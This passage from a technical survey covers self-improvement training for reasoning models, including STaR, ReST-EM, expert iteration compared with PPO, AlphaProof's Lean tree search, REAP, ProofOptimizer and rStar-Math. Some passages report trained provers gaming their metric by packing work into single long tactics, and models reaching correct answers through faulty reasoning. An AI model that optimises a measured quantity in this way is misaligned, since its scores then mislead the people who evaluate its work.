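| Five worked examples | Final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | No loop | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five worked examples | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
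| Human solutions | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Single steps | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have almost the same rate of wrong answers, but the model that learned only from final answers reached about a fifth of its correct answers by faulty reasoning. In one such solution, the model correctly finds that a man uses six face masks a day. To get the total for two days, it then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubles the six to get 12. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one were enough, so small differences in the last column mean little.

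Selecting single steps required thousands of human labels but did no better than selecting whole solutions with the outcome reward model. The outcome model seems to have learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in other subjects, since a wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer.

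### ReST-EM and expectation maximization

ReST-EM, the method in *Beyond Human Data*, applied the same loop to larger models and harder problems. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, used PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. Each round sampled 32 solutions per math problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct ones for each. ReST-EM dropped rationalization because in early tests it produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

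The "EM" stands for expectation maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the solution that leads to the known answer. The aim is to raise Z(x), the model's acceptance rate on a problem. For any distribution q that covers only acceptable solutions,

log Z(x) ≥ Σ q(y|x) · log [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

The method alternates between two steps, each of which raises the right-hand side.

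- **E-step:** Keep the model p fixed and find the best q. This is the filtered distribution p·v/Z from the first section, and with it the two sides are equal. In practice, this step is the sampling and filtering.
- **M-step:** Keep q fixed and adjust the model to make Σ q(y|x) · log p(y|x) as large as possible, which is ordinary supervised training on the accepted solutions.

After the E-step, the right-hand side equals the old log Z. The M-step cannot lower the right-hand side, and the new log Z is at least as large as the resulting value, so the acceptance rate cannot fall. With many problems, it is the average of log Z that cannot fall. The argument assumes that both steps are exact, and it applies only to the training problems.

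The results show why the second limitation matters. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but most of the gain on the MATH test problems came in the first round. On APPS, the test score fell in the second round. The team suspects overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH. Overall, the largest PaLM 2 model gained 6.3 percentage points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS, slightly more than the smaller models.

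To test whether repeating the loop helped, the team sampled three rounds' worth of MATH solutions from the base model and trained on them once. The resulting model scored 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The later rounds therefore seem to have supplied better data. But the difference is small, and in another test the model did slightly worse with 4,000 training questions than with 2,000, which suggests results varied by chance from run to run.

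Like STaR, which retrained the original GPT-J each round, ReST-EM retrains the original PaLM 2 instead of continuing from the latest model. Only the training data carries progress from one round to the next. Repeated training on a narrow set of problems can damage a model's other abilities, and restarting limits how far the model drifts from the original. In ReST-EM's experiments, the two approaches scored about the same on APPS, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data.

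ReST-EM also beat training on human solutions. In a comparison using about 5,000 MATH questions, a model trained on one correct model-written solution per question did better than a model trained on one human solution per question, perhaps because a model learns more easily from text like its own.

Zelikman and colleagues found in STaR that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 produced more correct answers that came from bad reasoning, and consistently made the trained model worse. ReST-EM used 0.7 throughout. The difference is likely due to ReST-EM's stronger base model, because a larger share of its correct answers would come from sound reasoning.

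### Filtered training as a policy gradient

Training on accepted solutions looks like imitation, but its first step is also a step of reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one. The expected reward on a problem is then the acceptance rate:

Z(x) = Σ p(y|x) · v(x,y)

To raise it, a policy-gradient method moves the network's weights in the direction ∇Z(x), where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight. Because ∇p = p · ∇log p,

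∇Z(x) = Σ p(y|x) · v(x,y) · ∇log p(y|x)

This is an average over the model's own samples, so N samples give the estimate

(1/N) · Σ v(x,yᵢ) · ∇log p(yᵢ|x)

Every rejected sample has v = 0, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. This leaves the sum of ∇log p over the accepted solutions, which is the same direction that supervised training on them would take. Zelikman and colleagues give this derivation for STaR. It is exact only while the samples come from the current model, and because these loops take many training steps on one batch, it is only approximate in practice.

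The number of solutions kept per problem also changes the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that dividing by the number of successes instead of by N gives an estimate of ∇log Z(x), the gradient of the log acceptance rate. In the example from *ANCORA* (2026), a single success in eight tries then counts eight times as much as it would when dividing by N. Keeping every correct solution therefore targets the average acceptance rate, while keeping one per solved problem comes closer to targeting the average log acceptance rate, which gives hard problems more weight. ReST-EM's cap of 10 solutions per problem falls between the two.

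### What ignoring failures costs

Ignoring failures doesn't change the average gradient in that first step. The probabilities of all solutions always add up to 1, so Σ p · ∇log p = 0, and subtracting any constant b from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. If b is 0.9 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time, each success has a weight of 0.1 and each failure −0.9, while the plain filter gives them weights of 1 and 0. Both give the same direction on average, but the filter's estimate is noisier because every batch pushes the model strongly towards whichever correct solutions were sampled.

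Over many steps, training only on correct answers narrows the model's range of answers. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on successes alone quickly lowered entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and made answers shorter, while training on failures alone kept entropy high and made answers longer. Both eventually damaged the model's reasoning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that training on failures alone can raise accuracy without reducing variety. Lowering a wrong token's probability raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to their existing values. This helps only if the model already favours good alternatives, which may be why *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on successes worked better on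 logic tasks where the model was weak.

Discarding failures makes training more stable. As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains, an objective that only raises log-probabilities has an upper limit, since no probability can exceed 1. But log-probabilities have no lower limit, so repeatedly training against the same failures can wreck a model.

Failed solutions can also be useful in other ways. V-STaR, a successor to STaR described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), uses them to train a verifier, with reported accuracy gains of 4% to 17%. The text before a wrong answer can evidently be worth imitating too. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trained models to imitate solutions with wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.5% on mathematics whether it had imitated right or wrong solutions, but on tests of general reasoning it averaged 66.2% after imitating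 wrong ones and 51.4% after imitating right ones.

### Expert iteration against PPO

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a more elaborate method would do better. They compared expert iteration with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that learns from failures as well as successes, uses a value model and limits the size of each update. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of word problems. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per problem, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and retrained the base model each round. These are single-answer scores for the larger model:

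| Starting point | Test | Before | Expert iteration | Best PPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | GSM8K | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| Two worked examples | GSM8K | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| Two worked examples | SVAMP | 5% | 69% | 52% |

Expert iteration matched or beat PPO except on GSM8K, where it scored a point lower. It stopped improving after two rounds when it started from human solutions, and after four or five otherwise. On GSM8K it used about ten times as many samples as PPO, though both took about a day to train. Cutting the samples per problem from 96 to 4 removed the difference in sample count but lowered its score by a few points.

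One explanation that Havrilla and colleagues offer is that luck plays no part in these tasks. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows how luck can limit improvement, using the example of two slot machines, one of which pays out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. A player who starts by choosing at random and then imitates the choices that paid out will pick the better machine only 50.5% of the time, which is 1% of the possible improvement. A mathematics checker, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same text, so a perfect copy of the accepted solutions would always pass. PPO has done better than expert iteration in earlier work on human preferences, where the reward comes from a learned and unreliable scorer. Havrilla and colleagues think that PPO's limits on how far the model moves help there, and expert iteration has no such limits.

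Their other explanation is that neither method explored much. When the 7-billion-parameter model was first fine-tuned on human solutions, expert iteration raised its pass@96 from 72% to 80%. But stopping that fine-tuning halfway gave 76% without expert iteration, so about half of the apparent gain only made up for too much training on a narrow set of solutions. They conclude that the models mainly drew on what they had learned in pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text.

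When Havrilla and colleagues trained without human solutions, however, the 13-billion-parameter model's pass@96 on GSM8K rose from 27% to 83%, so within 96 tries the trained model solved many problems that the prompted base model had missed. They discount this gain because fine-tuning on human solutions gives almost the same result, 84%. The base model's prompt, which had only two examples, may also have understated what it could do. The smaller model reached 45% without human solutions, compared with 72% with them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does add abilities, but that too many updates on already solved problems hide them.

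### Starting without human-written code

One way to test whether pretraining both enables and confines exploration is to remove it. In *Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation*, Defferrard, Rainone and colleagues (2024) started with small language models that had random weights and saw no human-written code. A search guided by the model looked for programs that solved given problems, and the model trained on the solutions. As it learned more about programming, the search became more efficient and solved harder problems. This loop resembles AlphaZero's more than STaR's, because search has to find the first successes, which a pretrained model would get from its existing knowledge. They used the loop to study how the speed of learning depends on the search method, the difficulty of the problems and how computation is divided between search and training. Results from small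 models don't show that the approach would work for the large programs that people write.

In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had instead started from pretrained models and removed the need for human-written problems. Their models wrote both programming puzzles and solutions, and a Python interpreter checked that the solutions worked. Training on the verified pairs more than doubled test accuracy.

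Code also offers a way to reuse failures. When a program produces the wrong output for a task, *CodeIt* (2024) relabels it as a correct solution to a new task that asks for that output. CodeIt can therefore learn from every program it samples, while giving priority to those that solve real tasks.

### How later practice absorbed the method

By 2025, reinforcement learning had become the main way of training models to reason. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as the default choice in many projects. GRPO samples several answers to each problem, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The paper compares GRPO with RAFT, which is essentially the ReST-EM loop run in small batches, each continuing from the latest model. Each batch had 1,024 problems, with four answers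 per problem.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with RAFT and to 56.3% with GRPO. Correcting RAFT for slightly outdated samples and limiting the size of its updates brought its score to 56.1%. RAFT learned faster at first, but its entropy fell quickly and GRPO overtook it. Most of GRPO's advantage over simpler reinforcement learning came from ignoring problems where every answer was wrong. Training on those problems hurt a version of REINFORCE that gave failures a reward of −1. These results suggest that failures contributed little to the final score, and that training on them in the wrong way was worse than leaving them out.

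Filtering sampled solutions is still useful alongside reinforcement learning. Russo calls sampling, filtering and then fine-tuning "a core component of post-training pipelines", and DeepSeek-R1 combines these steps with reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes supervised fine-tuning as a common warm-up before reinforcement learning. The training examples can come from a stronger model or from repeated rounds of the model's own output. STaR itself is now used mostly as a baseline, as in *EpiCaR* (2026), which notes that STaR often improves accuracy but worsens calibration, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

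## AlphaProof: search against a proof checker

A filter that compares only final answers will accept some bad reasoning. In formal mathematics, a program can check the reasoning too. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians write both a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step is valid. This check is about as reliable as using the rules of Go to decide who won a game, though it doesn't cover whether the formal theorem means what its author intended.

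A Lean user usually works backwards from the goal. Lean displays the proof state, which lists the available facts and the goals still to prove. The user enters a tactic, a command such as "start an induction on k" or "apply this library theorem", and Lean returns either a new state or an error. The proof is complete when no goals remain. This resembles a one-player game in which states are positions and tactics are moves, but it is harder to learn than Go for two reasons. There are infinitely many possible tactics, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. There is also no opponent of matching strength, so a prover that fails on a theorem far beyond its ability gets no easier version to practise on.

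### Earlier provers

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) made up for the lack of an opponent by giving their prover statements that ranged from easy to hard, mostly without proofs. The prover was a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-f. In each round it searched for proofs, always continuing from the goal it predicted would have the shortest proof. The researchers then retrained the original model on all the proofs found so far.

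To test the ladder, they generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, up to six layers deep, and supplied proofs for only 100 other, easy inequalities. After several rounds, the loop had proved 6 of the 800 deepest, while repeated search without retraining had proved none. This is a gain in the second of the three senses from the first section, although six is a small number.

The team also translated 327 textbook and competition problems into Lean by hand. Training on the full set of statements raised the single-try score from 25.9% to 29.6% on miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 test problems from school-level competitions. The training took about 2,000 days of computation on an A100, an Nvidia graphics processor.

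*Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reached the same level with far fewer resources by letting a language model pass difficult goals to a "hammer", an older kind of tool that selects relevant library theorems and calls conventional automated provers. On the same miniF2F problems, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, the hammer raised the model's score from 24.2% to 29.9%. Jiang and colleagues estimate that repeating the expert iteration in Isabelle would have taken 500 hours on a TPU (Google's AI processor) and 100 hours of human translation. The comparison is rough because the proof assistants differ, but a good way of finding library theorems apparently helped about as much as eight rounds of training. The two methods can also be used together.

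Neither system used a tree search like AlphaZero's, but *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) adapted one. The main change was to handle tactics that split a goal into several subgoals. Because every subgoal needs a proof, each simulation follows all of them at once and multiplies their estimated chances of success. Two subgoals with chances of 90% and 50% give the tactic a value of 45%. The prover also updated its network continually instead of once per round, and more frequent updates made it learn faster and perform better. Its best version proved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems within 64 tries, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f.

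Lample and colleagues also tested what the network should copy and got the opposite result from the one in Hex. On theorems in Metamath, another proof system, a network that copied the search's preferences among tactics scored 51.6%, while one that copied only the shortest proof found for each theorem scored 68.6%. The likely reason is that a second-best move in a board game is often still playable, whereas a plausible tactic can leave a subgoal that is impossible to prove. Even if the search visits such a tactic many times, those visits are wasted and don't show that the tactic is good.

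### The network and the search

AlphaProof combined this kind of search with far more problems and computation. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters and two outputs. Given the current Lean state, the policy output generates candidate tactics, and the value output predicts how many more tactics the proof needs, expressed as a negative number (−5 means five more). The network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

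At each new state, the network samples six tactics. Lean runs them, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. The selection rule is AlphaZero's with a few adjustments. At each state the search takes the tactic with the highest

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √( Σ N(s,b) ) / ( N(s,a) + 1 )

As before, N counts visits and π is the network's probability for the tactic. The weight c(s) on exploration grows slowly as the state gets more visits. Q now converts a number of steps into a score:

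Q(s,a) = γ^(−V(s,a) − 1)

V(s,a) is the estimated value of taking the tactic, counting the tactic itself as one step, and γ is 0.99. A tactic that finishes the proof has a V of −1 and a Q of 1, and one that starts a ten-step proof has a Q of about 0.91. For an untried tactic, the search subtracts 32 from the network's estimate for the current state, so it usually pursues a promising line for a while before trying the alternatives.

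The exponent 1/τ makes the probabilities almost equal, because τ is 200 in the settings Hubert and colleagues published. A tactic the network rates at 50% gets only about 3% more weight than one it rates at 0.1%. The policy therefore influences the search mainly through which six tactics it proposes, and hardly at all through how it ranks them.

Six proposals are very few when the possibilities are infinite, and the right tactic may not be among them. AlphaProof deals with this by progressive sampling. It draws another six tactics at a state whenever

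n(s) ≤ C · N(s)^α

where n(s) is the number of batches it has already drawn there, C is 0.01 and α is 0.6. By this rule, a state gets its second batch after about 2,150 visits and its third after about 6,840. The extra proposals go only to states that the search keeps returning to.

When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, AlphaProof adds an AND node, which counts as solved only when every subgoal has a proof. Among the unproved subgoals, the search favours the one that looks hardest, by replacing Q with 1 − Q in the formula. Proving the easy subgoals doesn't help if the hard one is impossible. The search passes the value of the hardest subgoal back up the tree, so a proof with one branch of three steps and another of ten counts as ten steps long, not thirteen. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule partly because it rewards splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

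AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole theorem until it finds a proof or a disproof or uses up its simulations. AlphaZero has to commit to a move and then search again from the new position, but a prover has no opponent to wait for. An early mistake in a proof wastes some simulations, but the search can go back and try something else.

### One theorem in the tree

Lample and colleagues illustrate their search with a small theorem about natural numbers: if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. Lean can prove it in a single step. If the network doesn't suggest that step, AlphaProof's search might go as follows, with made-up estimates.

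1. The network estimates that the proof needs four steps and samples six tactics. Lean rejects three. Two others start the same induction on k, so the search merges them. The last one swaps the order of the sums, which is valid but useless. Two branches remain.
2. Both branches are untried, so both have a value of −36 and a Q of about 0.70. The search takes the induction first. This creates an AND node with two subgoals. The base case is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. In the induction step, the prover may assume n + k ≤ m + k and must show n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1).
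3. Over the next simulations, the network estimates one step for the base case and two for the induction step. The harder subgoal sets the value, so the induction tactic gets −3, including itself, and a Q of 0.98. The other branch is still at 0.70, and the search stays with the induction.
4. In the induction step, the network proposes a library theorem by which a + 1 ≤ b + 1 holds exactly when a ≤ b. This reduces the goal to n + k ≤ m + k, which is the assumption, and one more tactic closes it.
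5. The base case simplifies to n ≤ m, which the theorem assumes, so a single tactic closes it. Both subgoals now have proofs, which solves the AND node and the theorem.

Lean then checks the complete proof again from the beginning. The proof's four tactics give the network four training examples, each pairing a state with the tactic that worked there. The swapped sums are not included in the training data. The value output learns to predict that the original theorem is three steps from completion, because the longer branch consists of the induction, the library theorem and the closing tactic.

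### Eighty million problems

A prover needs a large and varied supply of theorems to train on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. Few theorems existed in Lean, so the AlphaProof team trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, partly by translating each problem in many ways.

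The translator learned through a separate loop modeled on STaR. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand. For these problems, the model wrote out its reasoning and a translation, and AlphaProof, run with a small compute budget, tried to prove that translation equivalent to the expert's. When the proof succeeded, the reasoning and translation became training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The finished translator correctly translated 60% of 50 Olympiad problems on the first try.

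An error rate of that size does limited harm here because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Suppose a translation leaves out the word "positive", so that a theorem about positive integers now covers zero, where it fails. AlphaProof can prove the new statement false, and the kernel checks that proof just as strictly. The network then learns from a correct argument about a slightly different problem. In ordinary mathematics training, pairing a question with a wrong answer would reward wrong solutions. However, a mistranslated statement may be trivial or may not teach the kind of mathematics that the original problem required.

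### Choosing problems and learning from proofs

A program called the matchmaker picks the next statement for AlphaProof and chooses at random whether AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove it. New statements and those with mixed results get the highest priority. A statement's selection weight falls to a tenth after repeated failures and to a thousandth after 12 proofs in a row. Statements that AlphaProof has disproved leave the pool. These rules apply the earlier point that the most useful problems are those a model solves only sometimes.

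The matchmaker also sets the search budget. A problem starts with 250 simulations, and each recent failure multiplies the budget by 1.17, up to 16,000. Ten failures raise it to about 1,200. Hard problems therefore get more search without taking most of the computation at the start.

Failures affect only these priorities and budgets. The network trains only on proofs and disproofs, including 10% human examples from Mathlib. As a result, the value output learns how long successful proofs are, but its training data has no examples labelled as dead ends. GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search did use unproved goals to train their value estimates. Hubert and colleagues don't compare the two approaches, so it isn't clear whether leaving out failures made AlphaProof worse.

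The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equal to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days over the whole project.

### Results by budget

During training, AlphaProof proved or disproved most of its 80 million statements and improved steadily on problems it had never seen. It also needed less search. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, which earlier versions couldn't do even with far more. Jones measured a similar trade-off between training and search in Hex.

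Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F, on 258 non-geometry problems from past Olympiads, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The last two rows of the table show results with additional training on each problem.

| Average computation per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
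| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier system in the comparison, had solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. AlphaProof solved five times as many with two minutes of search, though that time doesn't include its training, which took a great deal of compute.

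### Training on variants of one problem

For the last two rows, AlphaProof kept learning after receiving the test problem, a method that Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations, possible intermediate results and analogous statements. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof runs the usual training loop on the variants and the original problem, and stops when it proves the original.

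This is the ladder of statements again, but built for a single theorem. It needs no solution to the test problem, because Lean checks every proof. Without a proof checker, it would be much harder to do safely, because the model might train on its own mistakes about the variants.

Test-time training scored about 15 percentage points higher than 12 TPU-hours of search on the Olympiad problems and 17 points higher on Putnam, but it used 500 TPU-days, or 1,000 times as much computation. Increasing search 360-fold, from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, had added 10.5 and 11.5 points. If search alone had kept improving at the same rate per tenfold increase, 500 TPU-days would have brought it to about 56% on the Olympiad problems and 53% on Putnam, not far below the 58.3% and 56.1% that the table gives for test-time training. Search may well level off long before that, so this doesn't show that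 the extra training was unnecessary. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation.

The method also uses a lot of compute in total. An average of 500 TPU-days on each of 258 Olympiad problems comes to 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training used.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The team froze AlphaProof before the problems for the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad came out, then tested it on them that month. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some of these required finding an answer as well as proving it, so Gemini generated 500 candidates for each, and AlphaProof ran ten-minute searches to rule out the wrong ones. It eliminated 99% of them on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on Problem 6.

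AlphaProof then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including Problem 6, the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days of test-time training. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the AlphaProof solutions full marks under the official rules. The two systems together scored 28 out of 42, which was in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold, although the contestants had much less time and no help from experts in Lean.

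Both combinatorics problems remained unsolved, and the benchmark shows the same weakness. These are the scores on past Olympiad problems by subject:

| Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics may be partly due to its supply of problems. In the test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator succeeded on 81.3% of algebra problems and 76.9% of number theory problems, but only 33.3% of combinatorics problems. AlphaProof can learn something from a faulty translation, but a mistranslated counting problem may not give it practice in counting. People also find combinatorics hard to put into Lean, and experts failed to translate one of the two combinatorics problems during the first day. But Hubert and colleagues do not isolate the cause,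 and combinatorial arguments may just be harder to find by this kind of search.

### Tree search or whole proofs

Many later provers kept the proof checker but dropped the tree. A whole-proof model writes the entire proof in one go, and Lean checks the result. Some of these models, including Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also write explanations in ordinary language. Whole-proof models need no value model and no software for managing thousands of proof states, so developers can train them with much the same tools as any other language model, but they get no feedback from Lean on one step before writing the next. Lean-STaR, which trains by expert iteration, falls in between because it proves step by step but writes informal thoughts before each tactic.

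In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an open and much smaller version of AlphaProof's loop. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, Reaper-1, trained on about 25,000 competition problems for 60 A100-days. The search budget doubled at each stage, from 512 simulations in the first to 8,192 in the fifth. They compare Reaper-1 with other open provers on miniF2F, using the scores those provers' developers reported in their own papers. Each prover in this table had 32 tries per problem.

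| Prover | Method | Parameters | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover | Whole proof | 4 billion | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proof | 8 billion | 84.6% |
| Reaper-1 | Tree search | 1.7 billion | 79.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL | Whole proof | 1.7 billion | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proof | 7 billion | 75.6% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Step-by-step search | 7 billion | 63.8% |

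Whole-proof models lead the table, but tree search is slightly ahead among models with 1.7 billion parameters. Neither result shows which method is better, because a "try" can be a single piece of text for a whole-proof model but is a search of up to 8,192 simulations for Reaper-1. Reaper-1 also uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model to look up relevant library theorems.

That helper seems to matter more than the parts taken from AlphaZero. Reaper-1 solved 195 of the 244 problems, compared with 193 without the value estimates and 188 when the search was cut to 512 simulations. With simpler lookup programs in place of the helper, it solved 185 or 165, depending on the program. This swap is a harsher test because Reaper-1 had trained with the original helper, but the result agrees with Thor's in showing that access to the right library theorem can help as much as a better search.

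Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning shortened both searches and proofs. On problems that the model could solve before and after training, the average search tree shrank from more than 2,000 nodes to 119, and the average proof from 21.7 steps to 5.2. This was partly because the model planned better, for example by introducing useful intermediate results. But it had also learned to pack several operations into one tactic, which counts as a single step however much work it involves. The typical tactic became more than three times as long, and Lean took more than three times as long to run it. AlphaProof also penalizes each tactic as a single step, and one of its published proofs, of a difficult inequality from the 2020 Olympiad, consists of two dense tactics. Lample and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by choosing the Lean proofs that took the least processor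 time.

By late 2026, miniF2F was no longer a useful test of the best provers, since AlphaProof had already come close to a perfect score. A small research group can run the open models in the table, but the strongest systems perform far better. Where developers haven't described a system's training, we don't know how much of its performance comes from tree search or expert iteration.

### Shortening proofs

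When a prover is rewarded only for correct proofs, nothing in its training favors short ones. Seed-Prover, a 2025 system, produced a 4,357-line proof of one Olympiad problem, about 16 times as long as the ordinary written version. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) used expert iteration to train a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten such proofs. There was no suitable dataset of long proofs paired with short ones, so the model had to generate its own.

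Training began with 145,000 machine-written proofs. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The shortest valid version became a training example if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. It also became the starting point for the next round, so the starting proofs got shorter as the model improved. The table gives the average reduction in length on new proofs, with an invalid attempt counted as no reduction.

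| Training | miniF2F, one try | miniF2F, best of 32 | Putnam, one try | Putnam, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| One round | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Two rounds | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

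Each round of expert iteration improved all four scores. Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt scores much more, but it lowered the best-of-32 score on the Putnam proofs because the model's attempts had become too similar. The third-round model was therefore the better choice for a search that makes many attempts.

Gu and colleagues ran such a search for eight rounds, each time shortening the proofs from the previous round. The average miniF2F proof fell from 334 tokens to 75, and the average Putnam proof from 1,468 to 811. With a larger budget, they also shortened four of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs by 44% to 54%.

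Shorter proofs usually ran faster, but a few became much slower because the model replaced an efficient argument with a brief command to check every case. As with Reaper-1's dense tactics, training reduced the measured quantity but sometimes made proofs worse in another way. When Gu and colleagues selected proofs by a measure of Lean's computation instead of by length, the slow ones disappeared and the proofs were only slightly longer.

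The shortened proofs may also make better training data. Gu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the original proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and another on the shortened versions, which averaged 85. The second copy did about 2% better on miniF2F. The gain is small and comes from one preliminary experiment, but it is consistent with the much larger gain Lample and colleagues got from training only on the shortest proofs.

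## rStar-Math and DeepSeek-R1: is tree search worth its cost for ordinary reasoning?

In AlphaProof's tree search, Lean could reject every invalid step. Most of the mathematics given to language models is in ordinary language, where a program can usually check only the final answer. In January 2025, two teams reported opposite experiences with tree search in this setting. Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia used it to train small models that solved competition problems (*rStar-Math*, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek tried it while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave it up (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1 became the stronger model, but the two projects differed in too many ways for that alone to show much about tree search.

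### How rStar-Math searches

In rStar-Math's search tree, each node is one step of a solution. The policy, a language model with 7 billion parameters in the main experiment, proposes a step by writing a sentence of reasoning as a Python comment, then the code that carries out the step. A program runs this code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the proposal if the code crashes. The policy normally makes 8 proposals at each point, and a solution can have up to 16 steps.

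This check is much weaker than Lean's. Suppose a problem asks how many of the numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. One proposed step adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 and gets 53. Another also subtracts the 6 multiples of 15, which the sum counts twice, and gets 47. Both run without error, although only the second is right. Running the steps in Python prevents arithmetic slips but doesn't show whether the model is calculating the right thing.

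The search therefore also scores steps by the final answers they lead to. Each simulation continues to a final answer, which counts as +1 if it matches the known answer and −1 if it doesn't. The program adds this value to the total of every step on the path, and a step's score is its total divided by its number of visits. If 7 of 8 simulations through the second step end correctly, its score is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. If only 1 of 8 through the first step does, its score is −0.75. The search chooses the next step using the same UCT formula as the plain Hex program, with c set to 2.

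Guan and colleagues then train a second network, the "process preference model", to score steps without running simulations. It could learn to predict the scores themselves, but these are rough, because a search has only 16 simulations to spread over the whole tree. They separate good steps from bad ones fairly reliably but can't say which of two good steps is better. The network therefore learns from pairs. At each point in a solution, the program takes the two highest-scoring steps that led to correct answers and the two lowest-scoring steps that led to wrong ones, which makes four pairs. Training minimises the average over the pairs of

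−log σ( r(good) − r(bad) )

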